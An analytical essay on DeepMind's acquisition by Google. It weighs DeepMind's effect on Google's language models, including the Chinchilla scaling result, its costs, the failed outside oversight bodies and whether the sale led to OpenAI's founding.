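But Hassabis inspired loyalty. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to him and his mission than to Google, and that few left, though Google was also paying them well. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that his employees were refusing $100m offers from Zuckerberg and that he wasn't even matching salaries to keep them, according to a headline on Fortune's *Google DeepMind* page. Amodei has an incentive to say this, and Anthropic's staff held shares that were rising fast. Still, money isn't always decisive. Musk recruited Sutskever from Google for OpenAI when the new lab had nothing to sell, as Fortune (2023) recounts. DeepMind would probably have lost several important people but survived, and the losses might then have pushed Hassabis into selling on worse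 terms.

If DeepMind's researchers had scattered, the founders' conditions would have been harder to secure, even if everyone had found a good job. Someone who joins a company alone can turn down a project, but has little hope of obtaining a safety board or a ban on military use. Legg might have continued his work at a university, with fewer colleagues and much less computing power. Google would have lost the least, because Page had already told his managers to spend heavily on deep learning. It would presumably have hired some of DeepMind's best people without promising anything about how it would use their work.

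## What Google would have built without DeepMind

Google would have had one of the world's strongest AI groups in January 2014 even without DeepMind. Over the next eight years, Google's own researchers produced most of the inventions behind its language models, while DeepMind worked mainly on games and science. The main exception was a 2022 DeepMind paper on how to train language models, which changed how the industry used its computers.

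### Google's AI in January 2014

Google Brain began in Google X, the experimental division that Sergey Brin ran. In a recorded talk, Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Brin remembers telling Jeff Dean to do whatever he wanted. He said roughly "oh, okay, cool" when Dean reported that his networks could tell cats from dogs.

In March 2013 Google bought Hinton's company, DNNresearch, which consisted of Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The year before, they had built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that won a major competition by a wide margin and persuaded much of the field that neural networks worked. Metz writes that Google paid $44m after an auction in which Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind also bid. DeepMind, which had little cash, offered shares and dropped out early.

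Page was also buying companies in other fields. In the second half of 2013 Google acquired eight robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, which made walking robots. In January 2014 it agreed to pay $3.2bn for Nest, a maker of thermostats that adjust to their owners' habits. That was about five times the highest reported price for DeepMind. Not all of these acquisitions worked out, and Google sold Boston Dynamics in 2017. But Page clearly had the money and the desire to look for another research group if he had failed to get DeepMind, though he would have had trouble finding one as good.

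### From translation to PaLM

Google's path to large language models started with translation. In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all at Google Brain, published a method called sequence-to-sequence learning. One neural network turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a second turns the numbers into a sentence in another language. Google Translate switched to this kind of system in 2016.

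In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search based on neural networks for three minutes a day, the company might have to double its data centres. Google therefore designed its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), specialised to do the arithmetic of neural networks very efficiently. Google began using TPUs in 2015.

The transformer followed in 2017. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer compares every word with all the others at once, so engineers can spread its training over thousands of chips. Its eight inventors worked at Google Brain or elsewhere in Google's research division, and none worked at DeepMind. In 2018 Google produced BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in words deleted from a text, and a year later was using it to interpret search queries. PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April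 2022, had 540bn parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and could write computer code and explain jokes.

DeepMind had some influence on this work. The transformer paper compares its results with those of ByteNet, a translation network from DeepMind. But the central idea of attention, comparing words with each other, came from the University of Montreal, and Google would almost certainly have invented the transformer without ByteNet.

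### What came from London

DeepMind's Atari agent (2013) learned to play video games from the pixels on the screen and the score by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. AlphaGo (2016) combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. WaveNet (2016) generated speech one tiny slice at a time, and Google used it for the voice of its digital assistant. AlphaFold predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for it. Gopher, a language model with 280bn parameters, appeared in December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI's GPT-3.

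Google would have had few of these without DeepMind, but DeepMind also depended on Google. AlphaGo ran on TPUs when it beat Lee Sedol, and Sutskever co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. *Book review*, a post on the blog Millicosm, points out that AlphaFold used a transformer. Before 2022, Google probably did more for DeepMind's research than DeepMind did for Google's language models.

DeepMind came late to language partly because Hassabis didn't expect much from it. Its original business plan listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among mistaken hypotheses, according to UX Magazine's *The Infinity Machine*, an extract from Mallaby's book. Hassabis thought a machine that had read all of Wikipedia would know a lot but wouldn't understand what a glass weighs, because it had never picked one up. He also assumed that human behaviour was too varied for any collection of text to capture.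 He now says he misjudged both points. People who test language models pass on some of their own experience of the world, and the roughly fourteen trillion words on the internet turned out to cover most of what people do.

Mallaby also reports that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The LessWrong *Book review* concludes that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing, data or parameters. The date comes from the reviewer, but Hassabis's admission supports the general point. That admission deserves more trust than most of what he told Mallaby because it reflects badly on him.

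### Chinchilla

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Developers measure its errors with a number called the loss, which they try to make as low as possible. They can give the model more parameters (N) or train it on more tokens (D), and either choice uses more computing. The total number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a large model that reads little and a smaller one that reads more.

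In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers should use most of any extra computing to make models larger. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the computing should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers built ever larger models and trained most of them on about 300bn tokens, whatever their size.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found that this was a mistake. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70m to over 16bn parameters, and estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of computing. They then set nine computing budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Loss fell and then rose as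 models grew, because the largest models used up the budget before they had been trained on enough data. Finally, they fitted a formula to the results. All three methods implied that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the computing, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much data.

DeepMind's researchers attribute their disagreement with OpenAI to details of how OpenAI ran its experiments. During training, a program adjusts a model's parameters in steps, which should shrink towards the end of the run. Kaplan's team at OpenAI used the same schedule for every run and took some measurements partway through, before the steps had shrunk. This made short training runs look worse than they were and distorted the estimate of how fast models should grow. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

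The formula from the third method splits the loss into a part that no model can remove, a penalty for being too small and a penalty for reading too little:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For Gopher, with 280bn parameters and 300bn tokens, this gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss comes from too little training data. A model with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens gets 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 with about the same compute.

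DeepMind built that model, Chinchilla, with 70bn parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, an exam with questions from 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse than Gopher in only four subjects. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, which Chinchilla beat more than a year early. *EfficientLLM* (2025) notes that because Chinchilla was smaller, it also needed less compute to adapt and ran faster.

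The experiment had weaknesses, although its practical advice held up. DeepMind could afford only two large runs to compare, and Chinchilla was trained on so much more text than Gopher that its training data may have included more of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues also gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one of the third method's estimates, which is far too narrow for a few hundred runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, criticises these intervals, refits the formula and gets results closer to those of the other two methods.

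Developers soon turned it into a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier models had missed by a wide margin.

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175bn | 300bn | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | 280bn | 300bn | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2022 | 530bn | 270bn | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 70bn | 1.4tn | 20 |
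| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 540bn | 780bn | 1.4 |
| LLaMA (largest version) | Meta | 2023 | 65bn | 1.4tn | 22 |
| Llama 3 (smallest version at launch) | Meta | 2024 | 8bn | 15tn | about 1,900 |

Later developers trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but ignores the cost of running the model. A company with hundreds of millions of users trains a model once and runs it constantly, so it can save money by training a small model for much longer than the rule recommends. Chinchilla thus made good models cheaper to offer to the public and high-quality text much more valuable to AI companies.

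### What DeepMind cost

DeepMind's accounts give a rough idea of what Google paid for all this. In the table, spending through 2020 is turnover minus profit, or turnover plus the loss in years when DeepMind lost money. From 2021, it is administrative expenses.

| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss | Approximate spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54m | −£302m | £360m |
| 2018 | £103m | −£470m | £570m |
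| 2019 | £266m | −£477m | £740m |
| 2020 | £826m | +£44m | £780m |
| 2021 | £1,365m | +£102m | £1,250m |
| 2022 | £1,081m | +£61m | £1,010m |

The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, which gives a slightly larger loss for 2017 than Hodson does. Staff alone cost £398m in 2018. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) states that all turnover was payment for research from other companies in the group, so the profits from 2020 onwards don't mean that DeepMind had found customers. Alphabet could make DeepMind profitable by paying it more, and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* mentions suspicions of creative accounting.

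Total spending over the six years was about £4.7bn. The figure is approximate because it depends on how Alphabet divides shared costs among its companies. In 2024, for example, expenses fell by £277m, which DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year attributes to lower charges from the rest of the group.

Even so, DeepMind was a small expense for Alphabet. In 2021, its most expensive year before the merger, DeepMind's costs equaled about 5% of Alphabet's research and development spending.

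### Faster, slower or neither

Google had enough money and computers to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, even while Alphabet was funding DeepMind, which weakens the argument that DeepMind's spending slowed Google's language models. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, estimates that training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $5m. DeepMind's 2019 spending would have paid for well over a hundred such runs, and Alphabet could have afforded them without closing DeepMind. GPT-3 also used only about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

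It is more plausible that DeepMind held Google back by drawing researchers away from language work. Vinyals, who had helped to invent sequence-to-sequence learning, moved from Google Brain to DeepMind and spent several years leading a project to play the video game *StarCraft II*. He might have kept working on language if he had stayed at Google Brain. DeepMind had more than 1,000 employees by 2020, and some of the others might also have worked on language at Google Brain, though many would never have joined Google if DeepMind had not existed.

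Google Brain had its own reasons for moving slowly. Gwern argued that neither Google Brain nor DeepMind believed in scaling the way OpenAI did. He thought DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, like the parts of a brain, while Google Brain was "entirely too practical and short-term focused" to gamble on one enormous model. Google Brain did build a model with more than a trillion parameters, but it used only a small part of its network for any given word. Brin largely agrees with Gwern, though he doesn't blame DeepMind. He says Google underinvested after the transformer paper, didn't take its own invention seriously enough and was too scared to show chatbots to the public.

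DeepMind could also have held Google Brain back in a subtler way. Alphabet's executives may have felt that they already had a lab working on AGI, and so seen no need for Google Brain to think that far ahead. Without DeepMind, Dean or Sutskever might have won approval for a large language model in 2018 or 2019. But Google would have had to be bolder than Brin describes, and Sutskever had left for OpenAI by then.

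The case that DeepMind sped Google up before 2023 rests mainly on Chinchilla. Google announced PaLM less than a week after the Chinchilla paper appeared, too soon for PaLM to use its advice. PaLM took more than four times as much computing as Chinchilla and scored 69.3% on MMLU, less than two points higher. Under the paper's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, Google would have used the same computing to train a model of about 145bn parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. For PaLM 2, in May 2023, Google ran its own scaling experiments and confirmed that model size and training data should grow together. So DeepMind's result did reach Google's main language models, but only around the time of the merger.

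Somebody else would probably have found the same result within about a year. Most of the 400 models were small, anyone who varied the training schedule could easily have spotted the error in the earlier work, and companies were about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. DeepMind also published its paper, so competitors gained as much as Google did.

DeepMind therefore probably made little difference to Google's language models before 2022 and helped them modestly after that. For the whole period before the merger, a reasonable guess is a 55% chance that it made less than six months' difference, a 25% chance that it slowed Google by more than that and a 20% chance that it sped Google up by more. Outside language, Google would have been much weaker without DeepMind, especially in reinforcement learning and science. Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement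 learning to teach language models to reason, though LeCun once dismissed it as the cherry on the cake, according to *Book review* on the blog AI Book Review. A Google without DeepMind might therefore have kept pace until 2023 and struggled afterwards.

### Acceleration and safety credit

A lab that helps its owner build powerful AI sooner leaves everyone less time to prepare, and that cost counts against its safety work. In the example of Crane and Harbour, suppose that Harbour's safety work is worth 6 points. Its other research brings Crane's most powerful model forward by eight months, and each month of lost preparation costs half a point. Harbour's credit is then

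6 − (8 × 0.5) = 2

At twelve months the credit is zero, and beyond that it is negative.

AlphaFold gave biologists a valuable tool without bringing general-purpose AI much closer, so it counts little against DeepMind's safety record. Chinchilla counts more, because it helped every major developer get more out of its computing power, though most of that harm falls under DeepMind's effect on the world instead of its effect on Google. Some people would also dispute that helping Google was harmful. If Google was more careful than its rivals, helping it stay ahead might have made the race safer, but Chinchilla did little to keep it ahead because its rivals could all read the paper.

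The same method can give a lab credit for its mistakes. If Hassabis's doubts about language delayed Google's models by a year, someone who wants AI to arrive later would have to count one of his biggest scientific misjudgements in DeepMind's favour. But the delay would also have given OpenAI room to take the lead, and whether that was good for safety depends on what OpenAI did with the lead.

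## The conditions of the sale and the failed attempts at oversight

Hassabis and his co-founders spent years trying to build formal structures before he came to prefer trust. They began with the January 2014 sale agreement, in which Google accepted their three conditions: no military use of DeepMind's technology, an ethics and safety board with outside members to oversee it, and a guarantee that the lab would stay in London.

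DeepMind deserves credit for Google's conduct only if these conditions, and the schemes that followed, led Google to decide something differently. Changes in how DeepMind ran its own projects may have been worthwhile, but they are a separate matter.

### What Google gave up in 2014

Google never published the agreement, so outsiders had to guess what the ethics board was for. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered whether DeepMind wanted the board as a basic precaution or as a last desperate attempt to prevent human extinction. They also said the purchase might simply improve Google's search engine.

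Hodson reported in 2019 that the founders and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, and that it would put any AGI DeepMind created under the control of the board. This was a major concession on paper, because Google was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a laboratory that existed to build AGI and agreeing that it might not control the result. But nobody knew how to build AGI, and researchers still define it in different ways, so the clause gave the board little to do in the meantime.

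In Mallaby's account, Don Harrison, who negotiated the deal for Google, said that its structure reduced Google's control, and Patrick Pichette, the finance chief at the time, said that people at Google were already comparing AI to atomic energy.

Harrison's remark implies a baseline in which Google owns its AI research outright and answers to nobody outside the company. Against that baseline, the conditions were a real sacrifice for Google, and DeepMind's founders deserve credit for securing them. Pichette's remark implies that Google's leaders already saw AI as both useful and dangerous, so they would have taken some precautions even if DeepMind had never come up for sale. In that case the founders deserve little credit, because they only wrote down what Google was going to do anyway.

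Both men could be right, since an executive who thinks of AI as atomic energy might want more control over it and be less willing to share that control with outsiders. Google's treatment of its other AI researchers is better evidence than either remark. There is no sign that Google created an ethics board for Google Brain or for Hinton's company, and it published its AI principles only in 2018. So the idea of formal oversight with outsiders almost certainly came from DeepMind, even if some of the underlying worry did not.

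Google also had a more ordinary reason to agree to the conditions. Facebook was bidding for the same lab and had dismissed talk of governance, so Google could make a better offer without raising its price. A buyer in that position will accept conditions that it expects to restrict it very little. Whether Google kept to them once they became a serious restriction was a better test of its commitment.

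The London condition has lasted longest. DeepMind is still based there, although Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers have seen power shift towards Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They fear the firewall between the two is breaking down now that Hassabis has stepped back. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying London remains central and DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

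It is less clear that DeepMind's distance from Google made Google more careful. A firewall that keeps Google's managers from interfering with researchers in London also keeps those researchers out of the meetings where Google decides what to launch. For most of the period before 2023, DeepMind had considerable freedom over its own work but little say over anyone else's. The military ban affected Google's business more directly, but it had lost most of its force by the time Google made its agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026.

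### One meeting at SpaceX

The ethics and safety board held its only known meeting in August 2015, a year and a half after the sale, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The board's members included Musk and Reid Hoffman.

According to a 2023 investigation by the *New York Times*, Suleyman warned at the meeting that people who lost their jobs to AI would blame Google, and that the company would have to share its wealth with them. Musk agreed. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, thought such fears were overblown, and so did Page, who expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. If this account is accurate, the board debated the future of the economy without reviewing any particular Google project, so it had no decision to change.

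The choice of members was also poor. Musk was well informed and sincerely worried, which is presumably why the founders wanted him. But he had also tried and failed to buy DeepMind, his seat let him see inside a competitor, and four months later he helped found OpenAI. A conventional company would have kept someone with those interests off the board, or at least required him to recuse himself.

The board doesn't seem to have met again. Its membership stayed secret, so nobody outside could ask a member why.

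### Project Mario

In August 2015 Google announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet, and make several of its more experimental businesses separate subsidiaries. This gave DeepMind's founders a chance to ask for more independence. The talks, known internally as Project Mario, ran from 2015 to 2019. Much of what is known about them comes from Mallaby.

The plan was to put DeepMind under a board of nine people: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members. On such a board, each side would need two of the three independent members to win a disputed vote. If each of these votes with DeepMind with probability *p*, regardless of how the others vote, DeepMind wins with probability

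p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If the independent members are neutral, *p* is 0.5 and DeepMind wins half of disputes. If Alphabet has a strong say in choosing them and *p* drops to 0.3, DeepMind wins about 22%. If *p* is 0.7, it wins about 78%. Whoever appoints the independent members and decides whether to reappoint them therefore holds most of the power, even though the board looks balanced in all three cases.

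Money was just as important, because DeepMind could not fund itself and Alphabet could have overcome almost any objection from a board by threatening to withdraw funding. The founders prepared for this in two ways.

The founders' plan to leave Google called for $5bn from outside investors, of which Hoffman had pledged $1bn. Google owned DeepMind's shares and code, so unless it agreed to a sale, the founders could only threaten to leave and hope that most of the researchers would follow. DeepMind spent about $4.9bn from 2019 to 2022, at the exchange rates of the time, so $5bn would have funded a lab of that size for those four years, until around the time ChatGPT appeared.

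The alternative was to get a guarantee from Google. By 2018 the talks had produced a term sheet under which Google would provide $15bn over ten years. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract, and most of its provisions are usually not binding. Still, the founders had made enough progress that Google was prepared to discuss paying for a lab it would no longer fully control.

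DeepMind never got the contract. If the $15bn had been paid in ten equal annual payments from 2019, DeepMind would have received $6bn by the end of 2022. Alphabet covered DeepMind's spending in those years, which came to $4.9bn, without any such agreement. DeepMind therefore got about four-fifths of the $6bn, but none of the power the contract would have given it.

In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Google had ended the negotiations. According to The Verge's summary of her story, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, the founders had proposed a legal structure like those used by nonprofits because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had spent on DeepMind. By that reasoning, each year's losses gave Google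 more reason to refuse.

DeepMind told its staff only in late April 2021 that the talks were over, long after they had ended by Mallaby's account. The talks may have continued in some weaker form, or the founders may have put off giving employees the bad news. Either way, employees had little chance to press Google for a better result while pressure might still have mattered. DeepMind told The Verge only that it had "explored different structures" within Alphabet and that it had operational autonomy.

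DeepMind's founders had set out to create a body that could check Google. Olson reported that a council "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would now oversee DeepMind's work instead. This was the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board.

No decision at Google seems to have changed because of Project Mario. The talks may have made Pichai more generous about budgets or slower to interfere, since he knew the founders might leave. But any manager who wants to keep his best researchers has that incentive even without a negotiation, and there is no public evidence that Pichai made concessions on safety.

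### The panel that could yell

DeepMind's most open experiment involved hospitals. In 2015 it began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, on Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses to patients who may have acute kidney injury. The Royal Free gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients, and in 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law in doing so. Streams displayed alerts from a standard formula that the English health service had already adopted, and used no AI.

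When DeepMind set up a health division in February 2016, it also announced a panel of unpaid outside reviewers. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had nine members, including its chair, the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, and Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. They signed no secrecy agreements and could speak freely to the press. They had £50,000 a year, which they could spend on experts they chose, and their only duty was to publish an annual report. Suleyman explained that he wanted people who could be angry and critical, "to yell at us". He admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some persuading.

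In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the director of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies with sensitive data to copy the arrangement.

In its first report, the panel asked DeepMind to publish all its future contracts with the public sector, with few or no redactions. It also wanted more contact with patients and professional bodies, fixes for any security weaknesses its auditors had found, and longer terms and a modest fee for its own members. DeepMind Health answered each point in *Independent Reviewers* (2017), promising to publish all future contracts with the health service, deal with the auditors' findings and pay each reviewer £6,157 a year.

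Some of these concessions were smaller than they look. DeepMind had already published three contracts before it made its promise, so the panel got it to commit to something it was already doing. The auditors found only one problem of medium severity, and DeepMind said that it posed no material risk. When the panel raised the possibility of hospitals using Streams to monitor staff performance, DeepMind replied that existing hospital software also recorded the time of various tasks. Still, the promise about contracts was specific and public, and anyone could check whether DeepMind kept it. None of the other bodies that DeepMind helped to create has produced such a clear result.

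For its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) examined the division's business model and its relationship with Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, and wrote 12 principles by which it meant to judge the division every year. One ruled out excessive profits from the public sector. Huppert said DeepMind should commit to being either a nonprofit or a business with reasonable profits. Otherwise, he warned, Alphabet might push it to use its access to data to make monopoly profits (Privacy International, *DeepMind ethics panel warns of potential for Alphabet monetisation demands*). BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) also reports the panel's call for clarity about profits.

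DeepMind's official reaction was warm. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". Mallaby's later verdict is much harsher.

In November 2018, five months after the second report, Google announced that it would move the Streams team into its new health division, and DeepMind disbanded the panel. The reviewers had planned to assess DeepMind against their 12 principles every year, but never did. Google abandoned Streams in 2021. Nothing suggests that the panel influenced the takeover, which was the most important decision about DeepMind's health work during the panel's existence. The panel could investigate and embarrass DeepMind, but it had no rights against Google, which could dissolve it by moving employees from one subsidiary to another.

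### The council that never met

In March 2019 Google announced its own outside ethics council. It was to have eight members and meet four times that year to consider issues such as authoritarian governments' use of AI, unfair algorithms and military work. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that Google cancelled it after little more than a week.

Thousands of Google employees had signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council over her remarks about transgender people and her organisation's doubts about climate change. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* adds that another member, Dyan Gibbens, ran a drone company, which revived arguments over Google's military work. Google cancelled the council rather than replace anyone.

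Google's 2019 advisory council changed no decisions, but it gives some idea of the oversight Google would have created without DeepMind's founders involved. It was public, it could only advise, and Google chose all its members and quickly abandoned it. The example isn't free of DeepMind's influence, since by 2019 Google had owned DeepMind for five years and had been discussing boards with its founders for most of that time. If anything, that influence should have made the council stronger. The council suggests that Google without DeepMind would have sought outside advice at some point but given outsiders no real authority.

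### DeepMind's own committee

While these schemes failed, DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to examine the company's projects, papers and partnerships, according to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022). Its members rotated and included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and experts in safety, security and policy. They could suggest that a team change or slow down its research, and could send a project to outside experts for advice. It is unclear whether they could stop a project against its leaders' wishes.

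AlphaFold is the best-documented case. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts about releasing its predictions of protein structures, who concluded that the program would not make it much easier to cause harm, given the practical obstacles. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to include them. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023) explains that low confidence often means a protein has no fixed shape, which biologists want to know. The committee then endorsed a plan that eventually made more than 200 million structures freely available.

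The process did change a decision, though it was DeepMind's decision and the change led it to publish more. The case shows that the process could competently review a scientific tool that few people at Google had any commercial reason to rush or withhold. It is much weaker evidence of what the committee could have done if DeepMind's managers, or Pichai, had badly wanted something its members opposed.

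The committee also applied DeepMind's operating principles, which ruled out weapons, surveillance and anything likely to do more harm than good. Kavukcuoglu and his co-authors describe them as consistent with Google's AI principles. So by 2022 the lab's rules on weapons added little to Google's public promises, unless DeepMind applied its rules more strictly than Google did.

The merged company has a more elaborate set of oversight bodies. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, the company's "longstanding internal review group", which evaluates projects and advises the teams behind them. Legg leads a separate council on extreme risks from AGI. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes a Launch Review forum, which approves the release of new models. An AGI Futures Council, made up of Google managers and Alphabet directors, makes recommendations,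 according to the same report.

Of all these bodies, the Launch Review forum has the most obvious power over Google, because it approves the models that the rest of the company depends on. DeepMind can claim some credit if the forum grew out of the old committee's habits. But any company that sells AI to a billion people needs a way to approve launches, and Google would surely have had one without DeepMind. The forum is not publicly known to have refused a model, and its members work for the unit whose models they approve. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs that unit day to day, promised staff "absolute intention and velocity" in a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He is also listed first on the 2022 article on careful release.

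### Could any version have ended better?

Mallaby concludes that no version of these arrangements could have ended better. An obvious reply is that the founders barely tried a good version. They kept the board secret, gave it no regular work and tied its main power to an invention that might never be made. Comparing the schemes helps test the two views.

| Scheme | Outside members | Open to the public | Power to block | How long it lasted |
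|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety board | Some | No | Over AGI only | One known meeting |
| Project Mario's board | A third | No | Yes, if Google had agreed | Never existed |
| DeepMind Health panel | All | Yes | No | Under three years |
| Google's 2019 council | All | Yes | No | Just over a week |
| DeepMind's review committee | None | Partly | Unclear | Survives in a new form |

The pattern mostly supports Mallaby's view. Google tolerated oversight when its own employees carried it out, but every body that included outsiders failed or disappeared. The health panel and the 2019 council both ended despite their openness, which helped bring about the council's end. The only proposal with real power over ordinary decisions never got past a term sheet.

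OpenAI's experience supports the same conclusion. Its nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company and used it in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned within five days because almost all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. DeepMind's board would have faced a parent company that also owned the lab's computers.

But the health panel also supports part of the reply. It had no legal power, yet it obtained a checkable promise within about a year because it could publish whatever it found. If the members of DeepMind's main board had been named in 2014 and required to report publicly every year, Google could not have let the board lapse after one meeting without somebody noticing. The board still would not have had a veto, but Google would have faced consequences for ignoring it.

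There is also a precedent for a tougher contract. When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board backed a decision to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever got around the decision by selling the Israeli business to a local company, and the ice cream stayed on sale. The board lost, but it still existed after two decades, whereas DeepMind's board had faded away within two years. It could also take Unilever to court because its agreement was enforceable.

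The wording of the oversight terms would have mattered most in January 2014, when DeepMind's founders had more bargaining power than they ever had again. Google wanted the lab, Facebook was an alternative, and Hassabis could still refuse to sign. The founders might have asked for a board with named members, four meetings a year, access to Google's plans for DeepMind's technology, and the right to sue. As a rough guess, there was a 35% chance that Google would have accepted such terms. If it had, there was perhaps a 25% chance that the terms would still have restrained Google after ChatGPT, when restraint became very expensive. The chance of both is about 9%.

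That is a low figure, and Mallaby is right that a better contract would probably have failed as well. But he is too confident in ruling out every version. Even a board that collapsed in 2023 might have been useful for the previous nine years, when Google had less to lose by listening to it. The founders also risked pushing so hard that Google withdrew, in which case they would have had to go back to raising money or sell to Facebook.

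The American standards body that Hassabis now proposes would avoid some of these problems. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, it would decide which companies count as frontier labs by testing their models against technical benchmarks, which it would update regularly. It would also have companies deal with weaknesses before and after release. Google could not dissolve such a body by reorganising a subsidiary, although it could still lobby the government that ran it.

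## Whether the sale caused OpenAI

Some critics blame the sale for the race between the big AI companies, as well as for its failed conditions. In their account, Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Elon Musk, who looked for a counterweight and co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. The race began after OpenAI released ChatGPT seven years later. If each step caused the next, the sale affected the world far more than anything DeepMind did inside Google.

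This is easier to check since Musk sued OpenAI and two of its co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in 2024 for abandoning the company's original purpose as a nonprofit. The case made many of their private emails public. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Email Archives*, collects them, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the trial exhibits. The jury never ruled on the merits because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Both sides had a great deal of money at stake when they testified, so their messages from 2015, when nobody was expecting a trial, are better evidence of their motives.

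### Musk, Page and Hassabis

Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he dated the conversation to 2015. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk decided that the opposite of Google would be an open-source nonprofit.

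The conversation between Musk and Page probably took place, since a *New York Times* article quoted under *OpenAI Email Archives* describes party guests gathering to listen. But Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, puts the quarrel in 2013, before Google bought DeepMind. If he is right, the sale can't have caused it. Even if Musk's date is right, Page held these views about machines whether or not Google owned DeepMind.

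Musk has also given two versions of how his friendship with Page ended. He once called the insult "the last straw", but in a 2025 deposition he said Page stopped speaking to him because Musk had hired Ilya Sutskever away from Google, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

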